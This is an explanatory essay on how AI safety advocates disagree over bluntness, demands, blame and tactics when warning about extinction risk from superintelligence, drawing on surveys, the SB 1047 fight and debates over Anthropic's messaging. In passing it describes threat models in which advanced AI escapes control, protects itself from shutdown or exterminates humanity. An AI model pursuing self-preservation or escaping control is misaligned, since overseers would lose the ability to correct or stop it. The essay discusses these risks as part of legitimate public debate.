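# Why the AI safety community is divided over tone, escalation and urgent language in public advocacy

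## What are AI safety advocates disagreeing about?

The AI safety community consists of researchers, policy staff, funders, writers and activists who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, including some employees of the companies that build it. Many think AI might kill everyone, a possibility they call extinction risk. They worry most about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. If such a system pursued aims its makers did not intend, people might be unable to stop it.

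People who share this fear still attack one another over how to voice it. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, hired the video producer John Sherman to direct its public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement; Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, called that view typical of the community's "anti-politics". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts both disputes. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and complained in a thread that senior people in the industry "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the thread.

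AI safety advocates disagree about more than tone. Their disputes involve at least five choices: how likely they say disaster is and how sure they sound, what they demand, whether they blame anybody, which tactics they use, and which audience they address. An advocate can make any of these choices without settling the rest.

### Five choices that come apart

People in the field often give a single number, p(doom), for the probability that AI causes human extinction. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) collects some well-known estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts it at 10–25%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, puts it above 80%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been writing about the danger for decades, puts it above 95%. People who give the same number may also differ in how confident they are in it, since one may offer 10% as a rough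 guess while another defends it as well founded.

People who estimate a high risk from AI do not necessarily use fierce language. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), wrote on X in September 2026, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also puts it at 10% or more, called that level of risk "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hendrycks's estimate is several times the 10% minimum that both men gave, yet his organisation's best-known text is one restrained sentence.

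Hubinger and Nanda spoke plainly, meaning that they said outright what they believe the danger to be, and as strongly as they believe it. Plainness concerns content, so a person can speak plainly and still be polite. Two people who both speak plainly can also sound very different if one thinks the danger has a one-in-ten chance of occurring and the other is nearly certain of it.

AI safety advocates disagree widely about what to demand. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which requests US government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can use the extra years to prepare, Axios' *First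 look* (2026) reported. A treaty proposal from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes further and would halt the race to superintelligence through "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". Campaigners use the word "pause" both for a halt and for an enforced slowdown in the development of more capable AI, so two supporters of a pause may want quite different laws.

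Blame is another separate issue. Coxon and Hubinger both said that AI could kill everyone, Hubinger while on Anthropic's staff. Coxon left Anthropic and, according to Common Dreams, accused both it and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". His accusation is moral condemnation, which goes beyond a plain statement of danger by telling the public that building advanced AI is wrong and that those who do it are to blame.

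Tactics range from letters and lawful marches to hunger strikes, blockades and occupations. Escalation means moving towards the confrontational end of that range. Activists who escalate can still make mild demands. In March 2026 protesters rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office under the banner Stop the AI Race. According to Transformer, protesters at such events typically ask chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does too. The treaty proposal, a technical paper, contains a far bigger demand.

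Advocates also disagree about whom to talk to. An inside strategy works through private access to officials and companies, while an outside strategy puts public pressure on them. Sherman says extinction is his main concern, but he thinks advocates have to "take side roads" and meet people who worry about their children or about a data centre being built nearby. Leicht wants extinction risk to remain the focus. He thinks the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's existing but vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

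These disagreements cause bitterness largely because advocates are judged by one another's conduct. Outsiders find it hard to tell the groups apart, and they tend to confuse the whole field with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through quantitative reasoning and that supplied much of the field's early money and talent. One group's blockade can therefore change how an official receives another group's briefing. Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radical groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. Bold advocates hope to widen the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support in public without looking absurd. Cautious advocates fear a backlash, meaning opposition to safety measures caused by how advocates spoke or acted.

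### From private persuasion to public campaigns

For years, most of the community deliberately avoided taking its concerns to the public. According to Transformer, members reasoned that loud warnings about a machine powerful enough to end the world would also advertise it, and might start a race to build it. They could point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which helped motivate the founders of OpenAI to start the company that later released ChatGPT.

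That episode supports the fear that publicity creates competitors. But it doesn't clearly support staying quiet, because the readers who went on to found a company were technologists with money and connections, the sort of people quiet persuasion was meant to reach.

A common complaint among the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) was that the AI safety community was "too insular". Richard Ngo, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said outsiders could not easily judge how far to trust the community's stated motives when those motives led to the same results as "deliberate power-seeking". Another interviewee, Daniel Filan, compared the situation to people alarmed about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

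Three publications in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, made the argument public. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the technologist Jaan Tallinn, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) noted that the letter cited "profound risks to society and humanity". More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not.

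Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In a *TIME* article the same month, he wrote that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected "every single member of the human species" to die shortly afterwards. He wanted an indefinite worldwide stop, and a passage about enforcing it by airstrike drew much of the attention.

The Center for AI Safety took a different approach in May with a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ...", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for a pause or blame anyone, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Company leaders who would not endorse a six-month pause were willing to sign a statement that used the word "extinction", which suggests that in 2023 people disagreed more about the demand for a pause than about how to describe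 the danger.

Researchers who work on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers, also criticized the letter. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe their complaint that the letter gave speculative risks attention that present harms needed more. Bristow and her colleagues also think that dividing the debate into two opposed camps is a caricature, since both sides distrust the companies' commitment to safety and support many of the same policies. But the caricature has shaped public debate, and advocates who speak of extinction have since faced the charge that they are distracting people from present harms.

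More AI safety advocates turned to mass outreach in 2025 and 2026. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and Kaste (2025) interviewed Soares for the American broadcaster NPR that month. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders in Berkeley, and in March Soares spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Others sought audiences online. The eight-week Frame Fellowship trains YouTube, TikTok and Instagram video creators to talk about AI safety.

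By the autumn, people inside the AI industry were also raising the alarm. One post in Coxon's resignation thread had 24 million views, according to Zeteo's screenshot. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Even some company leaders were calling for the race to slow down (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

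### The main groups

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is the oldest organisation in these disputes. Yudkowsky co-founded it and Soares is its president. For most of its history it did technical research and regarded persuading the public as a distraction, but it now puts much of its effort into public outreach and proposals for an international halt. ControlAI, a campaigning nonprofit that started in London, briefs legislators one by one and asks them to support a ban on superintelligence.

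PauseAI, whose American branch Holly Elmore founded, organises volunteers for lawful protest and lobbying. It says it condemns "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. The Center for AI Safety is closer to the scientific establishment. It does research as well as advocacy, and it is careful about who speaks in its name, as Sherman's case shows.

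Policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI write proposals and advise officials, work that depends on continued access. Much of their money comes from a few sources. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as a major player. Semafor listed Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz among rich donors to AI safety work, and one of its writers complained that such donors had an outsized influence on how Silicon Valley discussed the dangers of AI.

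The remaining group is safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know the technology firsthand and can sometimes change what their employers do. They are also the group that other advocates most often accuse of saying too little or working for the wrong side.

### How far experts differ on the danger

The dispute over tone is partly a dispute over the facts. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI risk, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, puts it at effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, takes these estimates as the ends of the range.

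The figures that advocates quote most come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One version of its question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Both figures are dated, since the respondents answered before the progress of the past three years. The question also combines extinction with a permanent loss of control that people might survive, so the 5% is not a forecast of extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the question.

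An older exercise asked about extinction alone. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 experts and practised forecasters estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Specialists in existential risk were the most worried group, with a median of 4.75%, and in nearly every group individual answers ranged from 0% to about 75%. Shendruk concludes that such numbers are hunches because AI has never wiped out a species like ours, so forecasters have no record from which to calculate a rate. This is a good reason to distrust the decimal places, and equally to distrust a confident zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the milder view that even subjective estimates are useful when governments set priorities.

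Many of the quoted estimates also differ in the outcome, time frame or assumptions they cover. Amodei gave a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...", which need not mean extinction, though his figure regularly appears in tables of p(doom). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Such details get lost easily. Shendruk, for example, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030.

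More recent surveys have asked different questions. In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, of whom 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9% saw more risks, Tech Brew (2025) reported. This is consistent with the 2023 result, because a person can expect AI to do good on balance and still see a small chance of ruin. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The threshold for a catastrophe was about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction.

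The audience matters a great deal. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, attendees gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. They had chosen to attend, and the organisers had changed the wording somewhat. Still, an advocate who mostly speaks to such audiences could easily misjudge how a working engineer will react to a claim of near-certain doom.

To find out why experts disagree, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, without drives of its own, that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others saw future AI as an agent that will tend to protect itself and escape control. Respondents also rated, on a five-point scale, whether they agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Safety researchers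 averaged 1.57, which is firm disagreement, while academics averaged 3.27 and engineers and researchers in industry averaged 3.57. Still, about three-quarters of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The least worried respondents also knew the least about the arguments. About 63% of the sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same few sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final aims. Field infers that advocates should begin by explaining the concepts. He may be right, but his data are equally consistent with people reading the literature because they are already worried. His sample included about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

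These differences contribute to the argument about language. Someone who puts the risk at 5% will think a colleague who announces that everyone will die is exaggerating, while someone who puts it at 95% will think a colleague who speaks of "meaningful risk" is hiding the truth. Researchers may disagree less about what to do than about how large the danger is. In a new survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

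## Should people in policy and AI companies say plainly that they fear extinction?

Many people who work on AI policy fear that superintelligence could kill everyone, yet when they meet officials they often talk about something more familiar, such as terrorists using a chatbot to make a biological weapon. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, calls this cowardly and thinks it has probably done harm. He posted the piece on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community debates, about two and a half months before his book with Yudkowsky came out. Most of the people who replied share his fear to some degree but doubt that bluntness gets better results.

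### The argument for courage

Soares argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment or ease and tend to copy it. An advocate who brings up extinction as though it were shameful will lead others to treat it that way, while one who brings it up as an obvious, serious threat is more likely to be taken seriously. Soares also sees no reason for embarrassment, since Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers in the field have all said there is a real problem.

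He also thinks that a mild request undermines a dire claim. Someone who believed that everyone was about to die would be unlikely to respond by asking companies for annual reports, so an official who hears the claim and the request together may suspect that the advocate wants something else. The book's online companion, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, argues that advocates who focus on a problem they consider secondary tend to be unconvincing, because they know why it is secondary. Their listeners conclude that they are confused or hiding something.

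Officials may be more worried than the advocates who soften the message for them. Soares describes a dinner in late 2024 at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried that self-improving AI systems could produce a superintelligence capable of "wiping us completely off the map", and that this might begin within three years.

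Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that softer messages can achieve enough. They argue that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would have little effect on the race to superintelligence, and they doubt there is time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the one that matters.

Under his post, Soares gave examples of what he considers plain and evasive speech. The plain ones include "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" and the statement that the race towards superintelligence is ridiculously risky and humanity should not be running it. The evasive ones include "In some unlikely but extreme cases, these companies put civilization at risk" and the familiar advice that even a very small chance of catastrophe deserves attention because the consequences would be so large. Both are evasive only if the speaker believes the danger is substantial. A biosecurity specialist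 who worries mainly about engineered viruses can be completely candid when talking to a senator about them.

By this standard, even someone building superintelligence can speak plainly. Soares approves of a developer saying that all AI companies should ideally be shut down, but that he is carrying on because he expects to do a better job than the next person. Soares thinks saying this is courageous if it is true of the speaker, though carrying on may be a bit cowardly.

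Soares uses "courage" to mean speaking plainly, which can be done politely. An advocate can tell a senator what he believes, say that they need not agree, offer to explain his reasons, and suggest working together in the meantime where their interests overlap. Soares grants that seeming arrogant or overconfident annoys people and can cause a backlash. A speaker also doesn't have to share Soares's near-certainty. One commenter who rejects the claim in the book's title still endorsed the advice that people should work out what they do believe, even if it is only that the threat is real and society is doing too little about it, and say so without shame.

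### What the book's endorsements prove

Soares had been urging people to speak plainly for a few years and had not always persuaded them. He had begun collecting stories like the one about the dinner only in the past year or so, and he could not share all the details. The advance praise for the book gave him evidence he could publish. As he remembers it, he and Yudkowsky approached only seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly. A sixth, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, gave a qualified statement. The seventh said they had no time, which Soares suspects was a polite refusal.

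That is an impressive response to a book with such a title, but seven is a small number, and Soares does not explain how he chose them. The endorsements, reproduced on the book's website, also differ in what they endorse. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, said the book makes a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Suzanne Spaulding, a former homeland security official, said only that the authors raise an incredibly serious issue that demands attention. Shanahan doubted that AI is on course to cause extinction but conceded that his doubt "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part", and he thought the policy proposals deserved serious consideration.

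Soares reports that other groups were less forthcoming. Cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would do so publicly. People whom the authors reached through a remote personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, were nearly all encouraging. The authors tried to keep a table of their approaches, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate an overall rate.

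The endorsements are good evidence that respected outsiders will read a blunt warning about extinction and publicly praise it. This matters because many people in Washington had assumed they wouldn't. The endorsements are much weaker evidence that bluntness works better than restraint, because nobody sent a milder book to a similar group. The silence of elected officials also weakens Soares's case, since they would have to pass the laws.

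Soares's dinner story has a similar limit. One commenter observed that it shows which beliefs appeal to officials, but little about how an advocate should express them. Soares answered that the official's reply had surprised the other guests, and that they had spoken more bluntly at later meetings, which he thought had worked well.

### SB 1047, a defeat that both sides claim

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have regulated the developers of the most powerful AI models. Soares describes it as more or less requiring annual safety reports. This understates the bill, which would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed a weakened version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

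Some of Soares's friends helped draft the bill, and he had advised them to be much more explicit that AI threatens extinction and to give the bill real force. After the veto, one of them concluded that his advice had been completely wrong. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and that watering it down a little more might have saved it.

Soares thought the bill's mildness had hidden its purpose. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz had warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and that J.D. Vance had said it would protect established technology firms from new competitors. Soares took these remarks to show that politicians saw either needless rules for an ordinary young industry or an attempt by large companies to write rules in their own favour. He thought few of them saw an attempt to prevent extinction, and that nothing in the bill gave them reason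 to.

But the quotations are weak evidence. Both men were talking about AI regulation in general, and neither had a vote in Sacramento. A politician who dislikes regulation will find these arguments useful whatever a bill's stated purpose. Newsom, who did decide the bill's fate, objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. That objection doesn't clearly imply that the bill was either too strong or too mild.

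The veto does not favour either theory, because both predict it. The friend's theory predicts that a bill slightly too strong for the governor will fail, and Soares's predicts that a bill worded too timidly to make its purpose clear will fail. Soares himself says that the evidence "didn't actually discriminate" between them. Testing them against each other would require putting a milder bill and a blunter one before the same governor at about the same time.

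The two sides judge the bill by different results. The friend wanted it to become law. Soares recalls expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he warns that hindsight may have coloured his memory. He thinks people came away from the actual bill believing that annual reports could largely take care of the problem, and that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously. A commenter asked him which opponents would have supported the bill if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares did not name anyone, and replied that he had no firm view on whether a blunter bill would have passed.

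Two milder laws have since passed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require leading AI developers to disclose their safety practices. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says Anthropic supported both and helped minimise their side effects, for example by exempting smaller companies. The friend could reasonably cite these laws as support for watering down. They don't settle the argument either, because they passed later and with a leading AI company's support, and because Soares would deny that disclosure rules deal with the danger.

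Timing also complicates Soares's own evidence, because the boldness that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023. As the endorsements came in, the friend admitted that they were "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window, but remained unsure whether SB 1047 should have been bolder. One commenter thought the window had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable, and that bold speakers were getting undue credit. Soares replied that congressional staff had already been receptive in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before the Chinese company DeepSeek's models startled Washington. He also thought that blunt advocates had helped move the window by showing legislators demonstrations and arguments. His account is plausible, but only he and his companions were there to confirm it.

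### Obvious claims and tiny probabilities

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research nonprofit Redwood Research, agreed in a comment on Soares's post that speakers should not seem ashamed. But he objected to the post's original advice to share concerns as if they were obvious. If a claim isn't obvious to listeners, he argued, they may wonder whether the speaker is a fanatic or takes them for idiots. They will also feel less free to disagree openly, so the speaker won't learn their real objections. Shlegeris recommends stating the concern plainly while saying which parts are harder to accept. In his experience, people more readily believe that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take their belongings.

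Soares largely accepted this and reworded the post. He considers it obvious that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and that this is reckless. He thinks advocates lose sight of this because they spend so much time arguing among themselves about whether the risk is 25% or 90%. When an official asks how bad things look, in his view, they answer with that uncertainty in mind and convey only hesitation. Shlegeris doubted that this happens often. He thought more damage came from so many people who worry about AI safety working at AI companies.

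Warnings based on small probabilities have another problem. A commenter quoted Jeremy Gillen's point that people constantly hear that they should attend to some remote possibility because the consequences would be massive. They don't have time to assess each claim, so they learn to ignore them all. Philosophers call this tactic "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an enormous reward that is almost certainly imaginary. The commenter added that many critics of effective altruism believe its members' worry about AI rests on this kind of argument, and consider them manipulative for it.

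Soares agrees that such arguments do damage, and he blames them on a lack of courage because, he says, hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the danger is small. Other commenters named an exception, the researcher Quintin Pope, whose estimate was about 1%. Someone like Pope would find it difficult to speak plainly, because his honest view is that catastrophe is unlikely but would be terrible, and listeners have learned to distrust that message, so Soares's advice suits people with high estimates much better.

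One commenter, who put the risk at about 25%, had a different reason for caution. He felt he could not honestly say that the race "is ridiculous and should stop" without saying how, because many ways of stopping it would make matters worse. He compared the slogan to the demands of Iranian leftists who called for an end to the Shah's rule and then got a successor they had not wanted. Another commenter replied that people in this position usually tell outsiders that stopping is naive, without adding that they would stop if they saw a good way to do it. The first commenter conceded that he had sometimes made this mistake.

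ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* offers a practical compromise. A policy adviser who tells a legislator that AI poses an extinction risk will probably be asked "How so?", and then has to prove the claim without the authority to do so. ControlAI's adviser instead cites the 2023 extinction statement, whose signatories include Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies. The legislator still hears the word "extinction", but the claim now rests on the signatories' authority rather than the adviser's. This fits Soares's argument fairly well, since he also tells advocates to remind sceptics who else is worried.

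Not everyone agrees that advocates say too little about extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that much of the field's outreach has centred on catastrophe, while legislatures move slowly or backwards despite public support for safety rules. Its writer and Soares may have heard different speakers. The public sees the field mainly through open letters and books, while Soares is complaining mostly about private meetings in Washington.

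### Whether leaving things out is lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, had made a harsher accusation two years earlier. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) describes people who would like AI progress to stop but consider this infeasible, so they campaign for something weaker while avoiding outright falsehoods, and think they are being tactical. Leahy and Alfour say that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the motive, and that those who do it to gain influence are lying for personal gain.

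Leahy and Alfour's main example was the "responsible scaling policy", a company's promise to tie the development of stronger models to safety measures. Some safety researchers praised these policies loudly but said only in private that a saner world would stop. As a result, the two often heard that they were a minority and that most of the community opposed stopping. The silence of moderate people made it harder for everyone else to speak plainly. "If you feel stuck in the Overton window," Leahy and Alfour wrote, "it is because YOU ARE the Overton window." If fifty respected experts said the same thing together, none of them would look eccentric.

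This is a good account of how a group can misrepresent its own opinion without any member lying. But it holds only if the silent people want what Leahy and Alfour want, and several said they did not. Christiano, whose silence the essay called the loudest, replied that he had never hidden his views and often said that building AI later and more slowly would be safer. Another commenter roughly estimated the chance of doom: 35% as things stood, 25% if the president ordered a pause in 2024 on training larger models, 5% if a good regulator enforced something like the scaling policies, and 3% if the whole world stopped AI progress, including chip production, for at least ten years. Someone who believes those figures can campaign for a regulator rather than a national pause without concealing anything.

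A third commenter said he would gladly press a button that stopped progress towards human-level AI for fifty years, but he objected to making everybody announce that they would. He argued that scientists helped the climate cause by saying publicly that warming was real, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy hurt it. His distinction between describing a danger and prescribing a remedy considerably weakens the charge of lying, because a researcher may owe the public an honest account of the risk without having to disclose every policy he would impose if he had the power.

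The hard cases involve what people say about the danger itself. One commenter, who had interviewed policy staff while evaluating a grant, believed that many promoted rules on AI-made bioweapons while worrying more about AI taking over. He did not consider this lying, because people in politics routinely leave things out, but he would if they played the risk down when asked directly. Another commenter brought up Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. At a Senate hearing, Gary Peters had asked Matheny what risk AI with human-level generality posed and whether it would matter soon. Matheny answered, "I don't know. I think it's a really difficult question," and then recommended audits and controls on computing power.

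The commenter thought Matheny's answer, "I don't know", concealed what he believed. Someone else replied that calling it a lie was a stretch, which is fair given how widely expert forecasts differ. Still, the senator had asked, and the answer did not tell him how worried Matheny was. A follow-up essay, *On Lies and Liars*, rejects the defence that omissions are not lies. A later one, *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, again criticises advocates who raise awareness of AI but leave out extinction because that is easier.

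### The case for small steps

The interviewer had also heard that policy staff hold back for fear of what they call "poisoning the well". For example, some enthusiasts might go to Washington and ask for a licensing scheme without knowing how Congress works. Staff there would be polite to them and laugh about it afterwards. When an established organisation brought a similar proposal six months later, people would already associate the idea with fools. The interviewer thought this effect was real, but worried that fear of it made everyone say the same cautious things, so the Overton window never moved.

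Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy and posts as tlevin, defended caution in 2024. He thought the community focused too much on shifting the Overton window, the range of ideas considered acceptable, and too little on the risk that a radical proposal can make its supporters and their other ideas look unreasonable. He argued that busy officials judge quickly, by signs of credibility and consensus. The effective groups he had seen looked for small wins that were useful in themselves and left less to ask for later. He called this the "ratchet effect" because he expected such gains to be hard to reverse.

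His example was a presidential order that required AI developers to report to the US government. It gave an office the legal authority and experience to collect information about advanced models, and a later law could expand both. But this step proved reversible when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though officials may have kept the skills they acquired.

Levin's opponents also knew Washington. One, who described himself as a longtime DC person, said that Congress now passes few bills and that these tend to be very large, which favours big requests. Akash Wasil had asked somewhere between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings, and none had complained about radical ideas. They disliked people who were uninformed or rude, or who had no specific request. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because officials who laugh at visitors only in private might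 also be tactful with Wasil. Levin answered that advocates have to explain more radical proposals better, so ignorance does more harm when the request is large.

Levin's argument applies more to demands than to plain statements of danger. He thought the 2023 extinction statement and the warnings of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were great, but he objected to asking particular officials for drastic action before they were ready. An adviser could follow both Soares and Levin by telling a senator that AI may well kill everyone and then asking for a modest reporting rule. Soares would say that the small request makes the claim look fishy. Levin would answer that the senator can grant it this year. No one has compared the two approaches in real meetings.

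Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and posts as lukeprog, disputes that cautious people are merely being polite. He says his own analysis since 2010 has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under conditions close to today's, probably everyone dies or loses power permanently, but he is less sure when he takes other people's judgments into account. He attributes his disagreement with Yudkowsky to how much confidence anyone can have about poorly understood future technology. Muehlhauser wants people who are nearly certain of doom to argue loudly and repeatedly, because he sees the lack of political will as the greatest obstacle. But he credits most of the concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes, to dozens of people who worked for years out of public view.

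Advocates disagree about whether those count as progress. Soares and Yudkowsky have watched acquaintances promote lesser concerns for years and see no result that would prevent superintelligence. Advocates also have little access to officials. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) reports that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. An advocate who gets half an hour with an official can use it to argue for a small rule that might pass or to explain a danger the official has never considered.

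Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes how advocates can seek small gains honestly. They can take the level of official interest as fixed and look for policies that reduce AI risk and also genuinely serve another government goal. Advocates then don't have to pretend to care about that goal, which addresses part of Soares's complaint. The approach doesn't address his worry that officials who never hear about superintelligence will not prepare for it.

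### Anthropic's public language

Safety staff at AI companies face the same choice with more at stake, because their employers are building the technology they fear. In January 2026, Amodei opened a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI by defending measured language. He urged readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", using language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought that this made a backlash inevitable and that by 2025 politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks.

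Amodei's remedy was to admit uncertainty and to intervene "as surgically as possible". He wanted governments to begin with simple rules that put little burden on companies, and to go further if stronger evidence of danger appeared. He thought this was fairer, since a law also binds people who doubt the risk and might turn out to be right. He also argued that a rule that wasted time without making anyone safer would discredit later ones.

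Even so, Amodei wrote in the essay that AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields might be one or two years away. He described several ways such a system might come to exterminate humanity, and said he hoped to "jolt people awake". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the essay as Anthropic's warning to the world. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) called it a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that it had a lot to offer readers who knew only the basics, and that it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic.

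Later in 2026, in an exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, accused Anthropic of a "candor gap" between its average public statement and the scariest paragraphs of Amodei's essay, and of a further gap between the essay and the truth as he sees it. Alexander had pointed out that Amodei publicly gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Bensinger replied that few outsiders know what this means, and that Amodei gave the figure only because an interviewer asked for it on stage. Anthropic's home page has no plain, urgent warning and does not ask visitors to write to Congress. Bensinger judges the company by whether an uninformed person would learn how dangerous the situation is from its statements, weighted by how prominently it displays them.

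That test is fairer than picking a single frightening or bland quotation, but Bensinger offers only examples, without a count. Someone could apply the test by sampling a year of Anthropic's posts, testimony and interviews, weighting each item by audience size, and asking ordinary readers how much danger they thought the material conveyed.

Bensinger's most telling example is Amodei's statement to lawmakers, in which Amodei mentioned "the abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" and recommended approaching them indirectly, through more imminent ones. Bensinger argues that even someone who favours the indirect approach cannot call a risk distant while expecting extremely powerful AI within a few years. Soares attacks the same habit in policy staff, but Amodei runs one of the companies creating the risk.

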